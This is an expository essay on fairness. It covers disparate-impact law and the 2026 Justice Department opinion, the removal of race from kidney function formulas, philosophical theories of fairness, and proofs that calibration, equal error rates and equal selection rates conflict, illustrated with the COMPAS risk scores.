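The justices did not decide whether disparate-impact liability was constitutional. In April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In a passage quoted by the Justice Department, he objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

On 9 June 2026 the department went further and declared the Guidelines unconstitutional in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out their numbers. It adds that the government may not push employers to do what the government itself is forbidden to do. On this view, unequal results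 matter only as evidence that an employer probably meant to discriminate. Workers must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists, while an employer need only show that the practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

The opinion treats aptitude tests and high-school diplomas as presumptively job-related, although the Court struck down similar requirements in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel reconciles the two by arguing that Duke Power's conduct was suspicious, since the company had rigidly segregated jobs by race and added a test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the *Griggs* Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent and still ruled against the company, so the 2026 reading is much narrower than the original ruling.

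Race-norming shows that the pressure the Office describes is real, but it is weaker evidence about employers today, because the 1991 Act and *Ricci* have closed off the most direct ways of changing results by race. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former federal employment officials also object that the Office's opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, and that it ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of Title VII.

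Automated hiring makes this dispute more important. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law sets the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows notes that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. It would be hard to show that such an employer meant to discriminate.

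Federal agencies have already begun to act on the opinion:

- The government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, which describes the practical effect on private employers as limited.
- In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces. Without those reports, the agency would find it harder to spot disparities.
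- On 28 October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers may use arrest and conviction records.
- The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

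None of this repeals the 1991 Act. A Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts, and workers can still sue. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep monitoring their selection procedures for disparate impact.

The main change since 1971 is again in the standard. The *Griggs* Court objected to unnecessary barriers whatever their purpose, while the Justice Department now objects only to barriers that probably reflect a discriminatory purpose. The department bases this position on a reading of the Constitution, not on new evidence about tests or workers. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that nobody can correct discrimination in a neutral, scientific way, because how strongly to intervene is a matter of values. He recalls that Solon Barocas, his co-author on the fairness textbook, warned in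 2017 that people might see many algorithmic fairness efforts as affirmative action in disguise and resist them.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Muscles produce this waste product and the kidneys remove it, so a high level suggests the kidneys are working badly. The estimate also accounts for age and sex, because both relate to muscle mass.

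From 1999, the standard American formulas adjusted for race too. Researchers had found that Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. A formula without race would have made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were, so the researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.21. A revised formula in 2009 reduced the multiplier to 1.159. The adjustment was defensible on Cleary's definition of bias, since it was meant to remove a consistent prediction error for one group.

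The usual explanation was that Black people had more muscle on average. Critics replied that the evidence for this was weak, and that race is a crude social category from which a doctor can learn little about a particular patient's body. They also pointed to the consequences for treatment. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated GFR falls to 20 or below. If the 2009 formula gave a white patient an estimate of 19, it would give a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level an estimate of 22, so only the white patient could start building up waiting time.

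In September 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new GFR formula that does not use race. Its developers had fitted it to data from Black and non-Black participants together, and reported its accuracy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year. The 2009 formula had overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 units among Black participants and 0.5 among everyone else. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 among Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 among everyone else, so the gap between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 units to 7.5. Without its race multiplier, the 2009 formula would have underestimated Black participants' GFR by 7.1.

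Doctors dropped the race adjustment even though the new formula was more biased by Cleary's standard. They did so partly because fewer of them trusted the muscle explanation, and partly because they had adopted a different standard, that a patient's race should not alter the result. The direction of the errors also mattered. Underestimating kidney function can bring a patient earlier specialist care and an earlier place on the transplant list, although it can also lead doctors to withhold a drug or reduce its dose. The task force also recommended wider use of cystatin C, a substance in the blood that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Combining the two gives more accurate estimates and smaller differences between the groups, so better measurement can remove part of the conflict.

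In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national transplant system, barred race-based estimates of kidney function for kidney listings. This did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost, so from January 2023 the network gave transplant programmes a year to find Black candidates whose waiting time should have started earlier and apply for corrections. For example, a candidate whose waiting time began in March 2021 gained two years if old laboratory results showed that they would have qualified in March 2019 without the race adjustment. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of about two years.

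Kidneys are scarce and waiting time counts heavily towards who gets one, so each correction also moved some other candidates further back. The corrections could not help patients who had died waiting, or those whose doctors had never referred them because the old estimate looked healthy enough.

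## Is there one concept of fairness beneath the differing judgements?

The doctors who added race to the kidney formula and the doctors who removed it could both say they were being fair to Black patients. Perhaps they shared one idea of fairness and disagreed about what it requires, in which case one side may have been mistaken. Or perhaps they were using one word for two different ideas, in which case both sides may have been right and clearer language would have helped.

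### One concept, many conceptions

In "Justice and Morality", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided the idea of justice into a constant part and a varying part. The constant part is the precept "treat like cases alike", together with "treat different cases differently". The varying part is the criterion for deciding which cases are alike. Hart compared justice with tallness. A tall child may be the same height as a short man, because the standard for "tall" depends on the kind of thing being described. People seldom argue about what makes a child tall, but they often argue about which differences between citizens should affect their taxes. Hart thought most complaints of injustice could be expressed almost equally well as complaints of unfairness, so his analysis applies to fairness too.

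Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, took up Hart's distinction between the concept of justice and conceptions of it. Anyone who accepts a set of principles for assigning rights, duties and shares has a conception of justice, and the concept is what the different conceptions have in common. People with different conceptions can agree that a just institution draws no arbitrary distinctions between people and strikes a proper balance between their claims, but they disagree about what is arbitrary and what is proper. When a lottery gives one worker $6 and another nothing, a meritocrat thinks the gap is arbitrary. A libertarian may think it arbitrary to take money from a winner who broke no rule. Rawls did not expect the distinction between concept and conception to resolve such cases, and wrote that it "settles no important questions".

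Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, looked for the common ground in examples rather than in a formula. In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, he imagines people who agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test harder cases against them. These people share the concept of fairness, but they have different conceptions of it if they explain differently why the standard cases are unfair. Two managers might agree that it is unfair to promote a cousin over a better worker, one because the job should go to the best candidate and the other because every employee should have a chance at it. They will disagree about whether to hold a lottery among all the candidates who could do the job.

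Dworkin used the distinction between a concept and a conception to explain what people do when they tell others to be fair. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly has examples in mind, but he may later admit he was wrong about one. His instruction has not changed, because he asked them to be fair, not to follow his theory of fairness. If he had given them a list of forbidden acts, or told them to apply Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception. Dworkin concluded that judges who apply a phrase like "equal protection of the laws" have to work out what equality requires, whatever its drafters expected.

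Dworkin did not say how many standard cases people must share before they share a concept. The experiments across countries show some common ground, but not much. In his later work, Dworkin relied even less on definitions. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Justice for Hedgehogs*, he urged philosophers to stop trying to define moral language and to argue, on moral grounds, for the best interpretation of each concept. On that view, people cannot settle a dispute about fairness by first establishing what "fair" means.

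### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

Hart called the precept of treating like cases alike "an empty form" until someone specifies which cases count as alike. Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the precept is superfluous even then. Suppose a bank's rule is to lend to every applicant who earns more than a certain amount. An applicant who earns enough but is refused can complain that the bank broke its rule, and pointing out that others with the same income got loans adds nothing to the complaint. Westen also thought that talk of equality causes confusion, and he recommended giving it up.

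The precept can accommodate almost any practice. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people see this as a model of fairness. The practice appears to treat different cases the same, but a defender of the precept can reply that all passengers are alike in the way that matters, and no fact about airport screening could refute this.

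The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt answered Westen with a case in which the precept makes a difference. Identical twins with the same history each commit a burglary and are equally to blame, and it is unclear whether probation or prison is the right punishment. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second thinks prison would have been right for both. Greenawalt argues that this judge now has a reason to choose probation, which comes entirely from the first twin's sentence.

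Burton's *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* quotes Westen's claim that statements of equality reduce to "simpler statements of rights". Westen could therefore say that the second twin has a right to the lighter sentence. But nobody can explain that right without mentioning the first twin, so it is no simpler than the precept. The precept still has limits. If a court had tortured the first twin, that would be no reason to torture the second. The precept also applies only after someone has decided that the twins are alike. It can rule out favouritism and whim but gives no basis for choosing between calibration and equal error rates.

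### Gallie's endless disputes

If the shared part of fairness is this thin, arguments about the rest may never end. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, W. B. Gallie (1956) argues that some disputes are endless even though each side has respectable arguments. He imagines a bowling game with no scores and no judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. They all accept that speed, direction and spin matter, but no rule sets how much each one counts. Gallie gives seven conditions for a concept to be contested in this way, and thinks that art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life" are examples.

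| Gallie's condition | Does fairness meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with an achievement | Yes. To call a decision fair is to commend it. |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes. A fair trial needs an impartial judge, a hearing and sound evidence. |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Some put accuracy first, others equal treatment of groups. |
| It changes with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes. The authors of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not foresee automated hiring. |
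| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Often, at least among specialists. |
| All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful. |
| Competition between the sides plausibly develops the achievement as well as possible | Unclear. |

Gallie added the last two conditions to meet the objection that the supporters may only think they disagree. On this objection, if one team tries to bowl fast and another tries to bowl straight, they are playing different games, and people who argue over which team is the champion are confused. Gallie replied that the teams are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating and adapting the play of one admired team.

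Fairness has no such founding example. People could point to the sharing of a cake or to a trial, but these are quite different achievements. For democracy, Gallie accepted a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms as the example. Fairness can meet the condition on those terms, but so can many muddled words. Evidence for the seventh condition is mixed, because the American psychologists who argued about test fairness from 1966 to 1976 sharpened their definitions but then mostly gave up without agreeing on one.

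So the objection has some force against fairness, since someone with a non-comparative complaint and someone with a comparative defence may be talking about different things. Gallie found only two descriptions of social justice in popular use: giving people what they merit, and providing a decent life for everyone who co-operates. He thought that any morality worth the name includes both, so the same person can be drawn to each.

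Researchers on automated systems now often call fairness "essentially contested". *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) uses the label to introduce a study of Kiva, a non-profit website where individuals lend small sums to borrowers in 79 countries. Kiva's employees tend to prioritise the concerns of the group they work with most closely, whether borrowers, lenders or the local organisations that arrange the loans. Each employee may know more about one group's problems, and might agree with colleagues after hearing about the others, so this variation does not show that the staff are in one of Gallie's endless disputes.

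Gallie also did not think that endless disputes make every position equally good. A wavering supporter of one team may switch to a rival because it brings out a quality that both sides already valued, while firmer supporters are only impressed. Similarly, a count of the people whom a calibrated tool has needlessly kept in jail might persuade an undecided official but only trouble a committed one.

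### Different goods and different relationships

Some apparent conflicts disappear if fairness doesn't require the same rule for every good. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political theorist Michael Walzer argued that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the people who share it. In his view, medical care should go to those who need it, honours to those who deserve them, and luxuries to those who buy them. Injustice arises when people use one good to obtain another that should be distributed on different grounds, as when a rich defendant buys an acquittal.

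Fair shares change when the meanings of goods change. Walzer's example is medieval Europe, where Christians treated the cure of souls as a common need and provided churches and priests for everyone, but left the cure of bodies mostly to private arrangement. Modern Europeans do roughly the opposite. On Walzer's account, both follow the principle that a community should provide for the needs it recognises.

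The contextualist David Miller instead tied the principle to people's relationships. In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), he matched need with close communities such as families, desert with associations that people join for gain, and equality with citizenship. A parent who spends more on a sick child, an employer who pays a better worker more and a state that gives everyone one vote can therefore all be acting fairly. Newey (2022), in *Fairness and close personal relationships*, also argues that close relationships are important to how people judge fairness.

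Miller explains variation in judgements of fairness without appealing to relativism, the view that standards of fairness are correct only relative to a society or outlook and that none is correct outright. He thinks the same principle applies to a Norwegian and a Kenyan in the same kind of relationship, and that either could be wrong about it.

Walzer came closer to relativism by holding that justice is relative to social meanings. He discusses an Indian village that divides its grain unequally by caste. He thought that if the villagers really accept the doctrines behind caste, a visitor may try to convince them that the doctrines are false, but cannot appeal to a standard of justice outside their shared understandings. In a review of Walzer's book, Dworkin objected that this leaves no way to criticise a society's own conventions as unjust. In his words, quoted in *Dignified Morality*, "justice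 is our critic not our mirror". The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin added that the powerful do more than others to shape a society's shared meanings. The villagers' agreement may therefore result from the inequality it seems to justify.

Walzer replied that a society's critics can hold it to its own ideals, since even rulers usually claim to serve everyone. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), he also described a minimal morality that people everywhere can recognise. Watching television news in 1989, he saw marchers in Prague with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice", and understood at once that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and to the privileges of party officials. This minimal morality is enough to condemn a secret police force, but it provides much less basis for objecting when a low-caste villager who accepts the hierarchy gets a small share of grain, the case that worried Walzer's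 critics. Miller's version handles this case better, because people can be wrong about which principle suits their relationship, but they can also disagree about which relationship they have.

### Three children and a flute

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a case of this kind in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Three children want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no toys of his own, and Carla spent months making it. Nobody disputes these facts, and each child would have a good claim if the others had said nothing.

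Sen suggests that utilitarians, who want to produce the most good overall, would tend to favour Anne, people who want to reduce economic inequality would favour Bob, and libertarians would favour Carla. Some Marxists might also favour Carla, because they think workers have a right to what they make. The children disagree about which reasons should decide who gets the flute, not simply about their own interests, since all three would gain from having it.

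Knowing more about the context might help settle who should get the flute. If it belongs to a school orchestra, Anne's claim looks best. If a charity is giving away toys, Bob's does. If Carla made it at home from her own wood, it seems to be hers already. But if the orchestra's teacher supplied the wood and Carla did the work, people who disagree about the flute will probably also disagree about which parts of the context matter. All three views are common within a single society.

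Sen concluded that even impartial, well-informed people may never agree on a perfectly just solution, but they can still agree on many comparisons. Supporters of Anne, Bob and Carla would all object to giving the flute to a fourth child who cannot play, owns plenty of toys and had no part in making it.

### Traditions and relativism

Alasdair MacIntyre thought such conflicts persist because modern societies have inherited fragments of several moral traditions. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines that rising taxes threaten the plans of someone who has saved to buy a small house and pay for a parent's medical care. This person thinks people are entitled to what they have earned. Another, struck by how arbitrarily wealth is distributed, thinks the taxes are just because the poor need the money. MacIntyre argues that their society has no agreed way of weighing entitlement against need.

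In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended the argument to standards of good reasoning. He thought that these also belong to traditions, such as Aristotle's or the liberal one, so nobody can compare traditions from a neutral position. Yet he denied that this leads to relativism, because the members of a tradition can face problems that they cannot solve by their own standards. If people in a rival tradition can solve those problems and explain why the first group failed, the first group has reason to concede. This describes how one side could rationally win, but it offers little help with the dispute over the flute, because Carla's libertarian supporters are not failing by their own standards.

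Relativists draw the conclusion that MacIntyre resisted. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compared moral claims to claims about motion. An object can be moving relative to one frame of reference and at rest relative to another, and neither frame is the correct one. On this view, an even split after a lottery could be right relative to the outlook of most Norwegians but not relative to that of most people in China. Relativists can therefore explain lasting disagreement without saying that a whole society is mistaken.

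Relativism also has problems. If each side is right relative to its own outlook, the two sides do not contradict each other, though relativists can reply that the sides still conflict in practice when they have to agree on one policy. It is also unclear whose outlook counts, since people within a country disagree too. If the majority's outlook decided what was fair, a reformer who opposed it would be mistaken by definition. Relativism does not support tolerance either, though people often assume it does. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams pointed out that "no society should interfere with another's values" is itself a moral rule for all societies.

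Universalists, who think that some standards of fairness hold for everyone, can attribute much of the variation in judgements to different facts and circumstances, and treat the rest as ordinary disagreement, which doesn't show that a question has no answer. Martha Nussbaum's essay *Non-Relative Virtues* (1988) supports this view by arguing that people everywhere have to divide limited resources, so different societies' ideas of justice are competing answers to one question. This is a good reason to think that those ideas are about the same subject, but it doesn't show that only one answer is right.

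People who need a standard for their own institutions may not have to settle this. In a later article, *Justice as Fairness* (1985), Rawls presented his theory as one for constitutional democracies, whose citizens could accept it without relying on "claims to universal truth".

### Bias as departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly defines bias as systematic departure from a genuine norm. Like Hart's account of justice, his definition has one part that stays fixed and another that varies. Bias is always a systematic departure from a norm, but the norm depends on what is being judged. For example, a referee should be impartial between teams, and a bathroom scale should show the right weight.

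Norms can conflict, so avoiding one bias can create another. Defenders and critics of the new kidney formula can use "biased" in the same sense and still disagree, because they prioritize different norms.

People can also disagree about what a norm requires. Suppose two viewers both understand what "balanced" means but disagree about where the political centre lies. A news programme that one considers balanced will seem consistently slanted to the other, and each will suspect the other of judging it from a slanted position.

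Kelly's definition of bias requires that the norm be genuine. If any standard counted, everything would be biased by some standard, and calling something biased would no longer be a criticism. But the definition doesn't settle which norms are genuine, so a universalist and a relativist could both accept it and still disagree about that. The definition may also be too broad, since a driver who always speeds departs systematically from a norm but is not biased in any ordinary sense.

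### Improving a definition or changing the subject

Conceptual engineers ask what a concept ought to be, as well as what it is. In a 2000 paper on gender and race, Sally Haslanger proposed asking what purposes a concept should serve and which definition would serve them best. She later distinguished the concept people think they are using from the one their practice follows. For example, a company may say it hires fairly, meaning on merit, while its managers mostly choose people current employees recommend. Once someone points this out, the company has to decide whether to change its practice or its definition.

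P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 to Rudolf Carnap's project of replacing vague terms with exact ones, on the grounds that a new definition may fail to address the old question. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. A statistician who answers a complaint of unfairness with a selection rate may likewise fail to address the complaint.

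One sign that a revised definition of "fair" is still about fairness is that it gives the right verdict on most of the agreed cases. Another is that people can still use the word to make the complaints they needed it for. A court that jailed the same share of each group by lottery would have equal selection rates. If "fair" meant only that, an innocent person jailed by the lottery could no longer call the sentence unfair. So equal selection rates might be one requirement of fairness, but a definition that required nothing else would no longer be about fairness.

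The ruling in *Griggs* is harder to classify. The Court extended the legal idea of discrimination beyond deliberate exclusion, which gave workers a new ground for complaint and left the old one in place. This is an improvement if the purpose of the concept is to remove needless barriers. Someone who thinks its purpose is to condemn bad motives will say that the Court replaced the concept with a different one. The two sides would have to agree on the purpose before they could use Haslanger's method to settle the matter. In the meantime, a more specific name would avoid misleading people. An employer that reports "equal selection rates" tells applicants what it checked, whereas "fair" suggests that it has dealt with their other complaints too.

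## Which fairness criteria cannot hold together, and why?

The main statistical criteria for fairness conflict, so even an employer that reports exactly which one it checked has had to choose among them. Darlington proved one of these conflicts in 1971, but most people who build automated systems learned of the problem from the dispute over COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail filled in a COMPAS questionnaire, and the software gave them scores from 1 to 10 for several risks. The main score is meant to predict a new offence within two years, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Critics have described the tool as using 137 inputs. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of these record a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk. (Northpointe, the company that developed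 COMPAS, now trades as equivant.)

In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with court and jail records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
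| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on two error rates. The false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants, and the false negative rate was much higher for white defendants.

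Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive parity. A flag was correct about as often for Black defendants (63%) as for white ones (59%), so a judge could read it the same way for both. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the customers, mainly judges, and that it looked very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals.

The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS with a test closer to calibration. Using ProPublica's data, they found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants rated low risk were arrested again, compared with 53% and 56% at medium risk and 73% and 75% at high risk. After they accounted for a defendant's score, age and sex, race added no significant information about who would be arrested again. The rates differed more on COMPAS's separate score for violent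 crime. At high risk, 38% of white and 47% of Black defendants had a new arrest for violence, although race again made no significant difference in the statistical test.

Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's methods. They pointed out that Northpointe had designed the main score for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and they thought it misleading to count medium scores as flags without also trying high scores alone. When they counted only high scores, the false positive rates fell to 5% for white defendants and 14% for Black defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 80% and 62%. The false positive rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to almost three times, so ProPublica's finding does not depend on counting medium scores as flags.

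Both sides had described the tool fairly accurately. Two theorems published within months of the dispute showed that no better-designed tool could have satisfied both sides.

### Why calibrated scores cannot also be balanced

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two adapt equal error rates to scores by requiring that the average score be the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't.

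To prove this, let p and q be the base rates in groups A and B. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The two balance conditions mean that x and y are the same in both groups.

Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If 50 people in a group have a score of 0.6, then 30 of them must have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it with the outcome.

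That average is also a weighted average of y and x. In group A, a share p of the people average y and the other 1 − p average x, and group B works the same way with q:

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p

q·y + (1 − q)·x = q

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

(p − q)(y − x) = p − q.

If the base rates differ, we can divide both sides by p − q, which leaves y − x = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the averages can be a full point apart only if y is 1 and x is 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both sides are 0 and the equation holds for any x and y.

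Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and people without the outcome have an average score of 0.2 in both groups. Calibration then requires people with the outcome to average 0.8 in group A but only about 0.53 in group B. A calibrated tool has to give group B lower scores overall, and because its predictions are imperfect, some people who will have the outcome get lower scores too.

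Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but don't guarantee them. If half of each group has the outcome, giving everyone a score of 0.5 meets all three, though it doesn't distinguish between people. A tool might also give half of group A a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, while giving everyone in group B 0.5. Both sets of scores could be calibrated, but the average score for people without the outcome would be 0.32 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

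The theorem applies whether or not the tool uses group membership, and whatever method produced the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the tool already has the exact rate of the outcome among people with each set of recorded characteristics, so a better statistical model would not help. To satisfy all three conditions, the tool would need characteristics that identify every person's outcome with certainty. Researchers including Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, have studied the separate question of how closely a tool can approach them.

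### The same conflict in yes-or-no predictions

The argument over COMPAS was mostly about flags rather than average scores. Chouldechova (2017) proved a version of the conflict for flags in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using an identity that links the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes (1 − FNR)pN true positives. For each true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 false positives for every 60 true ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

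FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor increases with the base rate, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The last two columns show two ways to treat group B.

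| | Group A | Group B, same PPV as A | Group B, same error rates as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 | 280 |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 39.1% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17.1% | 40% |

With equal PPVs, the false positive rate is 40% in group A and 17.1% in group B. The tool can raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging another 160 people, but then only about 39% of its flags in that group are correct. It could instead lower group A's rate to 17.1% and keep the PPV at 60%, but it would then flag only about 129 of the 500 people in group A with the outcome, and its false negative rate there would rise to 74%. In this example, a tool can equalise any two of PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate, but not all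 three.

The identity also shows how much of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates was unavoidable. In ProPublica's counts, the base-rate factor p/(1 − p) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63. But COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested and only 52% of the white ones. If it had flagged 72% of both groups and each group's PPV had stayed the same, the white false positive rate would have been about 32% instead of 23%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. So when PPVs are equal, unequal base rates force some difference in error rates, but they don't determine its size or which error rate differs. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs.

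Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, show the effect of changing only the base rate, the share of people who fail on parole. They imagine 1,000 women on parole, of whom 500 fail, for example by being arrested again. A risk assessment tool flags 300 of the women who fail and 200 of those who succeed, so both error rates are 40%, and 40% of the flags are wrong. They then double the number who fail, to represent a group of men. The tool flags 600 of the 1,000 men who fail and 200 of the 500 who succeed, so both error rates are still 40%, but 25% of the flags are wrong.

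Both error rates remain at 40% because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Adding more men who fail changes neither rate if the tool flags the same proportion of them. But the flagged men include both those who fail and those who don't, so adding more who fail lowers the share of wrong flags to 25%. Among the men the tool clears, 57% fail, compared with 40% of the women it clears. Berk and colleagues then adjust the tool so that the same percentage of cleared men and cleared women fail. This lowers the men's false negative rate to 20%, half the women's.

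A mistake by ProPublica had a similar effect on real data. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that its two-year dataset included too many people with new arrests, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the PPVs of 63% and 59% are probably too high.

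### Which pairs of criteria conflict

Equal selection rates also conflict with calibration and with equal error rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the conditions for all three pairs of criteria when base rates differ. Here, a score has equal selection or error rates if those rates match across groups at every possible threshold.

| Pair of criteria | What can satisfy both if base rates differ |
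|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only a tool whose output is unrelated to the outcome |
| Equal error rates and calibration | Only perfect prediction |
| Equal selection rates and calibration | Nothing |

For the first pair, a group's selection rate is

p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR.

If the error rates are equal across groups, only the base rate p differs. The selection rates can then match only if 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means that the tool selects people with and without the outcome at the same rate and so does no better than random selection.

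Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the conflict between these two criteria with a bank that uses a model to preselect mortgage applicants. In their example, 10% of 2,000 younger applicants and 33% of 6,000 more experienced workers would repay on time. If the model selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, it meets both criteria but doesn't help the bank identify who would repay. A useful model might select 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of the rest in each group, which meets equalized odds. But it would then select 26% of the younger applicants and 40% of the others, which violates statistical parity.

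Legal and professional frameworks often use equal selection rates as a criterion, but Bargh and colleagues, of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, recommend comparing base rates before relying on it. Smola and Smola prove that data transformed to satisfy both criteria no longer help to predict the outcome, so cleaning the data does not avoid the conflict.

The COMPAS dispute is about the second pair. When the tool gives flags instead of scores and only equal PPVs are required, the pair can hold without perfect prediction if the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Such a tool has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, even if it misses 40% of the people with the outcome in each. If clearances must also be equally reliable across groups, perfect prediction is the only exception left.

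The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also assumes that both criteria apply to the same output. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups whose base rates are 80% and 20%. A tool flags everyone with the outcome and 20% of those without it, so the flags have equal error rates in both groups. If flagged people get a score of 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second, and unflagged people get 0, the scores are also calibrated. But the scores are not balanced, because people with the outcome average 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other.

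Even if scores are calibrated in both groups, the PPVs can differ once someone sets a threshold. Suppose the tool flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or more. If half of the people it flags in group A have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.9, the group's PPV is 75%. If everyone it flags in group B has a score of 0.6, that group's PPV is 60%. Chouldechova makes this point to distinguish calibration from predictive parity, the criterion that Northpointe had used.

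The third pair can't hold together when base rates differ, because the average calibrated score in a group equals its base rate. If two groups have the same distribution of scores, they have the same average score and therefore the same base rate. Even perfect prediction can't avoid this conflict, since it selects each group at its base rate.

A calibrated tool can, however, flag the same share of both groups at a particular threshold. Suppose half of group A scores 0.8 and half scores 0.2, while half of group B scores 0.6 and half scores 0. A threshold of 0.5 flags half of each group, but a threshold of 0.7 flags half of group A and nobody in group B.

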